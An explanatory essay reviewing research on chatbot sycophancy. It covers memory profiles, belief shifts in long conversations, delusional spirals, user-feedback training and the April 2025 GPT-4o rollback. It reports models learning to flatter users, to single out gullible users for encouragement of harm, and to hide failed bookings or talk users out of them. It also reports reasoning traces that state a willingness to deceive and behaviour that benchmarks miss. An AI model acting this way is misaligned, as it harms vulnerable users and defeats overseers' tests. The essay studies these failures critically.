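Political agreement is different, because a model can't lean towards a user's politics without some indication of what they are. In the second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration or taxes. Students compared explanations written with and without their history, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their views. On average, the history made no significant difference.

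The students also rated the accuracy of each model's guess at their politics, from +2 for very accurate to −2 for very inaccurate, with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with a closer match, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess, compared with no guess, therefore corresponded to a match about 0.4 points closer for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. These differences are modest, and the study did not randomise accuracy. Students whose politics were easy to guess had probably talked about politics more, and may have differed from the others in other ways.

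Jain and colleagues built the profiles themselves because companies don't expose their memory features to outside testing. Other evidence also suggests that the profile is the larger problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, using artificial conversations in which a user reveals a misconception. The models deviated from the correct answer more often with a memory system than when they read the old chats, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts the notes. Researchers at Meta also measured more inappropriate agreement when models had a stored profile. A plausible reason is that notes leave out a claim's context. The woman's chats may contain her accusation, her doubts about it and an admission that she shouted first, while the note records only that her sister humiliates her.

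### When the model's own position moves

A model that sides with the user might still give a balanced assessment if asked for one. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that accumulated context can change that assessment too. They asked a model for its position on a question, had it debate or read at length, and then asked the question again. They use "belief" to mean only the position that the model states or acts on.

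In the debates, two models argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and whether to fulfil risky requests. Afterwards, GPT-5 had switched sides on 54.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. Reading had a smaller effect. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on issues such as gun control, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The researchers also had models choose actions, such as which software tool to use. In a further test, one model tried to persuade another. Stated positions moved within the first few rounds, while the choice of actions kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

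A model should change its position in response to a good argument. But when Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, the shifts didn't consistently shrink, so the models seem to have responded to the text's general slant as well as its arguments. If that holds for personal conversations, the woman couldn't undo the effect of forty evenings of complaint by deleting the worst accusation.

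The study adds a practical problem to Jain and colleagues' findings. Late in a long conversation, she might ask the chatbot to forget about being supportive and say what it really thinks. The answer would come from the same context that shaped the supportive replies, so it wouldn't be an independent opinion. A new chat without memory would be closer to one. The experiment differs somewhat from her case, though. The other party in the debates was a model instructed to persuade, and the researchers asked their questions immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long the shifts last as a conversation moves on.

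### How a perfectly rational user could spiral

None of this shows how the loop affects the person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with a mathematical model. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

In the woman's case, the question is whether her sister meant to humiliate her. Assume that the sister didn't, and that the woman starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

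1. She voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. At 50%, she is equally likely to voice either.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the view she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
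4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Say that she voices the suspicion and the chatbot reports something that supports it. Such a report is 3/5 likely if the sister was malicious and 2/5 likely if she wasn't, so the new belief in malice is

*(0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.6*

A second supporting report raises her confidence to 0.69, and a third raises it to 0.77. Each supporting report multiplies her odds by 1.5, so her confidence passes 99%, the paper's threshold for a catastrophic spiral, once supporting reports outnumber opposing ones by twelve.

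With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens, because the evidence favours the truth by three to two. The chance of ever falling twelve behind is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Sycophancy changes the odds of the next report. If *b* is her current belief in malice, the chance that the next report supports it is

*πb + (1 − π) × 2/5*

With *π* = 0.8, this is 48% when she starts, 56% after one supporting report, and 80% by the time she is 90% sure. Once her belief in malice passes about 0.53, the reports tend to raise it further. The same mechanism can lead her to the truth if she leans that way early on, which is why the simulated users split into two confident groups. When the chatbot is always sycophantic, half of them become confident in the false view. The chatbot only validates whatever view she has just voiced and has no goal of persuading her.

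Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first forbids the chatbot from inventing evidence. This helps, but the chatbot can still mislead by choosing which true facts to report. Each true fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring the sister, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of two points the other way, and a sycophantic chatbot can report that one. The second remedy tells the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic and lets her estimate how much. She still spirals more often than with an impartial chatbot when *π* is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery is easy to spot and she learns to discount it. Combining the remedies still leaves some risk, because sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents evidence.

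The danger to the informed user is small in absolute terms. If she correctly understands how the chatbot works, probability theory implies that she will be 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Most of the risk in the simulations therefore comes from misplaced trust. Calling the first user "ideal" is somewhat generous, since she reasons perfectly from a false assumption about her source. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase in risk affects many people when a product has a billion users.

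The model also leaves out much of the woman's situation. It gives the chatbot fresh evidence every round, while a real chatbot has only her account of the sister, and an ideal reasoner would notice that the chatbot was adding nothing new. The simulated user can't consult a friend, get bored or close the app. The paper's rough estimate that current models have a *π* of 50% to 70% comes from SycEval's rebuttal tests, which measure a different behaviour from choosing evidence to please the user. Participants in the three-week trial, who talked about many topics, didn't grow steadily more certain. The simulation shows that a user can spiral without being foolish, but it doesn't measure how common spirals are.

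It also covers only belief. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticizes accounts of sycophancy in general for focusing too much on how chatbots confirm or entrench particular beliefs. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that people in real cases often also spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others.

### Conversations that ended in delusion

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the real chat logs of 19 people. Some had answered a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, weren't in English or couldn't be parsed.

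A language model labeled each message, and a hand check of a sample showed moderate agreement with its labels. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had some marker of sycophancy, but the markers include summaries of what the user had just said, which don't necessarily endorse it. A more informative figure is the 37.5% of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. The chatbot often rephrased an idea, extended it and told the user it was important, which gave the user something larger to build on.

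One participant manually replicated a memory feature by asking the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality and pasting that text into new conversations. The participant kept refining the text until the chatbot claimed that it had caused "emergent behavior". Another participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

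Mehta and colleagues also used logs from 19 people, found through the same support group and media contacts. They split the loop between user and chatbot into four paths: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each party's influence on its own later messages. A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded by half within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the chatbot influenced itself most. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, while they multiplied the user's odds by about 1.5.

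This path is missing from the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which the chatbot responds only to the user's latest statement. If the estimate is right, a chatbot that stopped flattering the user could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with what it had already written. Developers would then need to test both whether a model avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

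These estimates rely on the order of messages in time, the idea behind Granger causality. The chatbot's messages "Granger-cause" the user's if including them predicts the user's later messages better than the user's earlier messages alone. This is weaker than ordinary causality because a shared topic can also link early messages to late ones, as when both parties spend three hours on a theory of faster-than-light travel. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

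Everyone in these samples had a bad outcome, so researchers also can't use the logs to determine how often such outcomes occur, or whether chatbots were just as flattering to people who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a long conversation may have been more inclined to romance.

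Even complete logs would show only what happened with the chatbot. Some of the 19 might have developed delusions anyway, since people had delusions involving radio and television long before chatbots existed. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who talked to a different chatbot or to none, and Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately encouraging delusions in an experiment would be unethical. *AI Psychosis (2026)* found that delusion-related language grew over successive turns, and grew more when the talk was about explaining ambiguous experiences, as in seeking reassurance or judging a threat, than when it was about describing them. The woman's question about her sister's motives is a mild, everyday example of seeking such an explanation.

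### A random sample of ordinary users

Anthropic's study avoids selecting extreme cases by starting from a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. The company kept one conversation per user, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. A version of Claude graded these for sycophancy, using criteria such as whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate.

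It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship advice, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the higher rates in Jain and colleagues' advice test, because the forum had judged every user in that test to be in the wrong, whereas many of Claude's users presumably weren't.

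The figures also give some evidence of the loop. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't, and users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic believes that pressure, together with a one-sided account, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, although people may also push back most in conversations where a neutral answer was difficult from the start.

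To test whether newer models could break a pattern of sycophancy, Anthropic gave them real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as their own. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one case, a user asked whether some text messages were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer under pressure, but Opus 4.7 replied that they weren't and pointed to the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier. Conversation history can therefore give a model evidence against a user's framing, even though it can also lead the model to repeat that framing.

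Random sampling makes the 9% far more representative of Claude's users than 19 volunteers could be, but the comparison is still missing. Anthropic says transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the conversations, users mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The woman might otherwise have called a friend who agreed with her just as quickly, or one who told her to apologise. Anthropic proposes to interview people after they receive advice, which would at least show what they did next.

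## How user approval shapes the next version of a model

A stored profile changes only what a model reads. But if the woman presses the thumbs-up button under a reply that says she was right to leave the dinner, her rating can help change the weights of a later model.

### From a tap to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one such procedure, for the chatbot Meta AI. A user who likes a reply can press and hold it to choose a "Love" reaction. The developers assembled a million examples from real conversations. Each contains up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label *y*, which is 1 if the user gave the reaction and 0 if not. They adjusted the mix so that 10% of the examples had loved replies.

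They then trained a reward model to estimate the probability *p* that a user will love a given reply. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

*−[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]*

The first term penalises a low estimate for a reply that someone loved, and the second penalises a high estimate for a reply that got no reaction. If the woman reads a careful answer, puts down her phone and thinks about it, that answer gets the same label in the data as a useless one.

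The reward model can score replies that no user has rated. The Love score was one of three that guided training. Another reward model imitated expert annotators who compared replies for helpfulness, and a third penalised harmful replies. The invented numbers below show how changing only the scores' relative weights can change which reply ranks first.

| Reply | User approval | Main signal | Total at weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Total at weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
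|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you were right" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| "How would your sister tell it?" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The quality of each reply is the same in the last two columns. The only change is that the developer has moved a fifth of the total weight to user approval.

### What a rating leaves out

A user may approve a reply within seconds of reading it. If she follows the advice and her sister stops calling the following week, the approval is still recorded in the data as a 1. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why such ratings can mislead. Users may like replies that support their biases, or approve of advice whose harms appear only later. They can't always see what the model did, for example when a booking fails without their knowledge. A few may reward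 bad behaviour on purpose.

The delay matters most for personal advice. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula soon finds out whether it works, so a thumbs-up probably means that it did. The woman may need weeks to find out whether leaving was wise, and she isn't asked to rate the reply again.

Approval of flattery can also mean different things. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users found the constant praise irritating, and some tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas to see if it would object. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and valued it as emotional support. People who write about a chatbot's flattery are a poor guide to users who haven't noticed it. Still,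 a developer who receives only a thumbs-up can't tell whether the reply comforted, informed or misled the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT‑4o. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift.

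OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a new model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it has since called wrong.

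The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it tested whether the new model pleased users, and training had just rewarded the model for good ratings.

OpenAI watched the release over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback was among the signals it had been monitoring, so feedback helped to reveal a problem that it had probably also helped to cause. (OpenAI doesn't say whether this feedback consisted of ratings or written complaints.)

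In its first post, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, revise its training methods and system prompts, and let users choose among several default personalities. The second post, on 2 May, was mainly about procedure. OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds to block a launch, even if the trial numbers looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates, which it hadn't done this time.

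Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a tap on a rating button, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbot was good for the user. By December the woman might be happy with her chatbot because it helped her make peace with her sister, or because she no longer talks to anyone who disagrees with her.

It is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports a test of the same model trained without the new reward. The company also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happens broadly. The episode is good evidence that a developer's tests can miss such a change, but weaker evidence about which factor caused it.

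### What a model learns from users it can sway

Williams and colleagues had already studied the effect of user approval in isolation the year before, but with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had been through safety training, and repeated the following steps:

1. The current model talks with simulated users, whom another language model plays.
2. The simulated users' reactions determine which conversations count as a thumbs-up and which as a thumbs-down.
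3. An algorithm called KTO adjusts the weights to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks with users again, and the cycle repeats until approval stops rising.

The researchers chose KTO because it can learn from ratings of single replies. Many other methods need someone to choose between two replies to the same message, which users seldom do. The researchers tried four settings.

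| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish they had expressed | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a trip | Replies that didn't mention a failed booking | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A chat in which they took the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the action's drawbacks |
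| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well in most of these situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy talk, because many people value a difficult truth. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into a majority who rewarded good advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement. Background notes hinted that users in the minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The result held when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

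Even such a small group can be enough for a model to learn to target them. Suppose that, of a hundred users, 98 approve only of good advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement gets two. A model that can tell the users apart can get all hundred. Targeting adds little reward, but it doesn't change the answers the other 98 users receive, so their ratings don't discourage it.

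To do this, the model needs some information about the user, which can come from a long conversation or a stored profile. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

### Remedies and tests that fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm without giving up user feedback. Adding conventional safety data to every round of training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. They also had GPT‑4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, veto harmful conversations before the next round. The veto often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really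 wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed much of the worst material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Existing benchmarks would have missed much of the change. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded encouragement, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved some therapy models' scores without making those models safer. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised could have the same weakness. If a model flatters only people who seem dependent on it, testers won't see the flattery unless some of their prompts imitate such people.

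### Reasoning that follows the reward

The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write a reasoning trace before each answer, which it hadn't done during training. They gave it two versions of the same user, one with the traits of the susceptible group and one without. The model almost never recognised in its traces that encouraging drug use would harm the user. Instead, the traces contained justifications for the behaviour that training had rewarded, which sometimes relied on a misreading of the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning).

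In nearly every trace, the model appealed to the user's own well-being, so it appeared to consider who the user was and what would be good for them. But its reasoning led it to encourage the people who rewarded encouragement and to caution everyone else. A trace that mentions a user's long-term good is therefore weak evidence that concern for the user shaped the answer.

Some traces also contained statements of willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a trace may not reflect the process that produced the answer, so these statements don't prove there was a plan either. They describe selected examples and don't measure how often each kind of reasoning occurred.

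### From simulated users to real ones

An experiment with simulated users can show how training responds to a certain kind of approval, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues consider their simulated ratings plausible for small minorities of users, and concede that the setting with risky actions is unrealistic. The simulation also covers only half of the feedback loop, because the model changes from round to round while the population of users stays the same. Nobody grows more dependent over the months or gives up on the chatbot after a bad experience. Except in the runs with added safety data, the simulated developer has no other reward to weigh against approval.

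Google's Gemma‑2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback could teach models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Repeating the full experiment with real users would mean releasing a series of increasingly harmful models to people who might be in distress. Later work has tested parts of the chain separately.

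### What Claude's users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real users approve of conversations that might harm them. The study comes largely from Anthropic and concerns its own chatbot, Claude. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The researchers could seldom tell from a chat log what someone truly valued or what she did afterwards, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to have this effect, in three forms.

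| Form | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted reality | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgement | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Distorted action | The user often delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across areas of life |

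The woman who asks for a verdict every evening would probably count as a moderate case of distorted value judgement. The definition doesn't require the verdicts to be wrong, which is one reason to read "potential" literally.

A version of Claude graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted reality appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two forms appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

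Actual harm was harder to find. The user seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

The flagged conversations often resembled the woman's. Sycophantic validation was the most common way users' picture of reality became distorted, and outright invention was rare. The distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt, and users had usually asked for the verdict themselves.

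The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any form received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and the pattern was similar across subjects. This fits the experiments in which people preferred to continue with an agreeable chatbot, but these ratings came from people using a product for their own purposes.

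Among cases of actual harm, approval was above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had apparently acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. The low ratings partly result from how these cases were identified, because the classifier often recognised them by the user's regret. Still, the contrast suggests that a rating can reflect harm only once the user has noticed it. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, so she has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

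Sharma and colleagues are cautious about causal claims. Each rating in the analysis applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. No one knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The study doesn't attribute the rise to any single cause. The feedback loop could have contributed, but the rise was gradual, while a new model arrives on a single day. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their vulnerabilities, or the people who give ratings may have changed.

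### Whether a preference model passes the approval on

What users like affects the next model only if the training signal also rewards it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model that imitates human choices between answers. A version of Claude wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, and the team kept the 360 most likely to prompt a disempowering reply, such as a flat verdict on a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

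In *best-of-N sampling*, the preference model scores *N* replies and the highest-scoring one is selected. A larger *N* gives the model more replies to choose from, and so more influence over the result. The share of disempowering replies would rise with *N* if the model tended to score them higher than other replies, and fall if it scored them lower. For comparison, the researchers also used one artificial selector that chose a disempowering reply whenever one was available and another that always avoided them. Under the real preference model, the share stayed roughly flat as *N* increased.

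Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. In this test it neither passed on the preference visible in users' raw ratings nor corrected for it. Because the prompts were artificial and the automatic grader sometimes labelled near-identical replies differently, the test could have missed a small preference in either direction.

### What raters prefer when they can compare

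A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, while the datasets that developers use to train preference models record raters' choices between answers to the same message. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, examines three such datasets. HH‑RLHF contains choices by paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study diverse values.

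An automatic grader placed each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share where they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH‑RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
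| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

These preferences are weak. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer wins about 59% of the time in both HH‑RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of the preference is also reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH‑RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, and a rater who prefers agreement with a true statement is probably choosing the better answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

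Questions like the woman's are an exception. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, much larger than for valid facts. The gap was 3.4 points in HH‑RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The paper reports categories with more than 100 cases, so some of these figures may rest on small samples. But of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like people who press a thumbs-up button, and they showed the strongest preference for agreement with these invalid claims. The preference for validation was also stronger in conversations where the user seemed less open to disagreement.

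A weak average preference doesn't rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. In their simulation with 2% susceptible users, ratings overwhelmingly favoured good advice, but the model still learned to encourage the susceptible users. Training can teach a model to behave differently in different contexts, so the risk depends on whether a context reliably predicts that agreement will be rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Their study can't show how often this happens, because it examined the ratings without training a model on them.

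### Flattery without a human rater

Such pressure comes from language models as well as from human judgement. Developers also use these models as judges to score answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues screened 3,602 values from real conversations with AI and picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

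They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small model from Meta, with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt and the judge scores them. Answer *i*, with score *r_i*, gets the advantage

*A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ*

where *μ* is the group's average score and *σ* is its spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the spread allows even a slight preference to count fully. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8 give the last answer exactly the same advantage as scores of 7, 7, 7 and 10.

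For each value, the researchers compared a rubric that emphasised it with one that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases with the first kind of rubric and 36.93% with the second. The rate with a neutral rubric was 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 percentage points compared with ordinary grading. The difference between the opposing rubrics appeared for all 20 values and was still growing, from 0.34 points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Training with a rubric can therefore increase sycophancy by accident, but the experiment can't show how often this happens because the researchers deliberately selected risky values.

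The largest effect in the paper involved no training. The researchers gave 14 models the same test messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user. A matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT‑4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message, the total increase fell to 2.42 points.

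That conversation on its own reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, whereas Jain and colleagues had found that long, impersonal filler increased sycophancy. The filler and scoring differed between the two studies, so length alone probably explains neither result.

The 6.97-point and 2.95-point figures both measure inappropriate agreement, although in different models. The 10.6-point figure from the preference data measures how often raters favoured the more agreeable of two answers, so we can't rank all three as causes of flattery. The figures do suggest that a developer who cleaned up its rating data and then added stored profiles might see little overall improvement.

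### Where in training sycophancy appears

If human approval were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had published the versions from each training stage. Across three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

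Most of the increase in flattering advice came before preference training, when the models learned from examples of good responses. On ELEPHANT, the benchmark for validation and framing in advice, the models scored between 41% and 53% after the initial training on text, and between 75% and 84% after learning from examples. Preference training then changed little. One model, OLMo 3, became 11.7 points more likely to echo users' stated opinions during a later stage, which rewards answers that software can check. Human approval doesn't obviously explain that rise.

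*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with multiple-choice questions and found that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. After the initial training on text, models already deferred to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when a user simply objected to an answer the model had already given, these early versions mostly kept it. Every version with later training abandoned its answer more often, even when the researchers compared answers in which the models had been equally confident.

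Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite on SycEval, the benchmark of factual rebuttals, where the earliest model versions gave way most. One reason may be that SycEval's rebuttals become increasingly elaborate, up to invented citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. The number of changed answers also depends on both how strongly an objection affects the model and how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues measure how sure a model is by its own answer's lead in log-probability over the suggested one. A user's claim that reduces this lead by 2 changes the answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 3. A model that has become surer of its answers may therefore look more independent even though users influence it just as much.

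These findings suggest that when the woman opens with a one-sided account, the model may accept it largely because of its training on ordinary text. When she replies "Are you sure?" and the model backs down, later training is a more likely cause. But later training uses both examples and preferences, so the findings don't show that human approval in particular is responsible.

These findings don't rule out user approval as a cause of flattery. Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it didn't test the effect of rewarding a model for live users' thumbs-up. Their results and those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues do undermine the broad claim that models flatter mainly because human raters like flattery. The evidence better fits a narrower claim that approval can push a model towards flattery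 when a developer gives raw user ratings enough weight, when people rate advice about their own conduct, and when the context reveals which users will reward agreement.

Learning from examples is not fully separate from learning from approval. OpenAI says that the example responses it uses for training come from people or from existing models. If an older model learned to flatter from user ratings and then wrote examples for its successor, the successor could learn to flatter before anyone had rated its answers.

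## How chatbots compare with recommender systems built for engagement

Training on users' reactions is older than chatbots. Many platforms train their recommender systems on what users do with each post or video. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with a tweet, such as retweeting it, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

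Suppose the woman also uses a video app. At first she clicks on half the cooking videos it offers and half the videos about difficult relatives. If each video about relatives makes her a little more interested in the next one, and cooking videos don't have this effect, the app can get more clicks by showing her more videos about relatives. Training that rewards clicks over several weeks will favour this, because a click counts the same whether she already had the interest or the app created it. The app can do this by repeating whatever led to high click counts, without having to represent an aim of serving or changing her.

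### How a training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues call this effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it receives. A recommender can change who uses it, for example by showing inflammatory articles that attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. It can also change what its existing users click on. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision warning is meant to make drivers brake, which also changes the data the system receives.

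The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* if the learner would. The researchers wanted to know whether changing the training procedure could reveal a hidden incentive when the score stayed the same.

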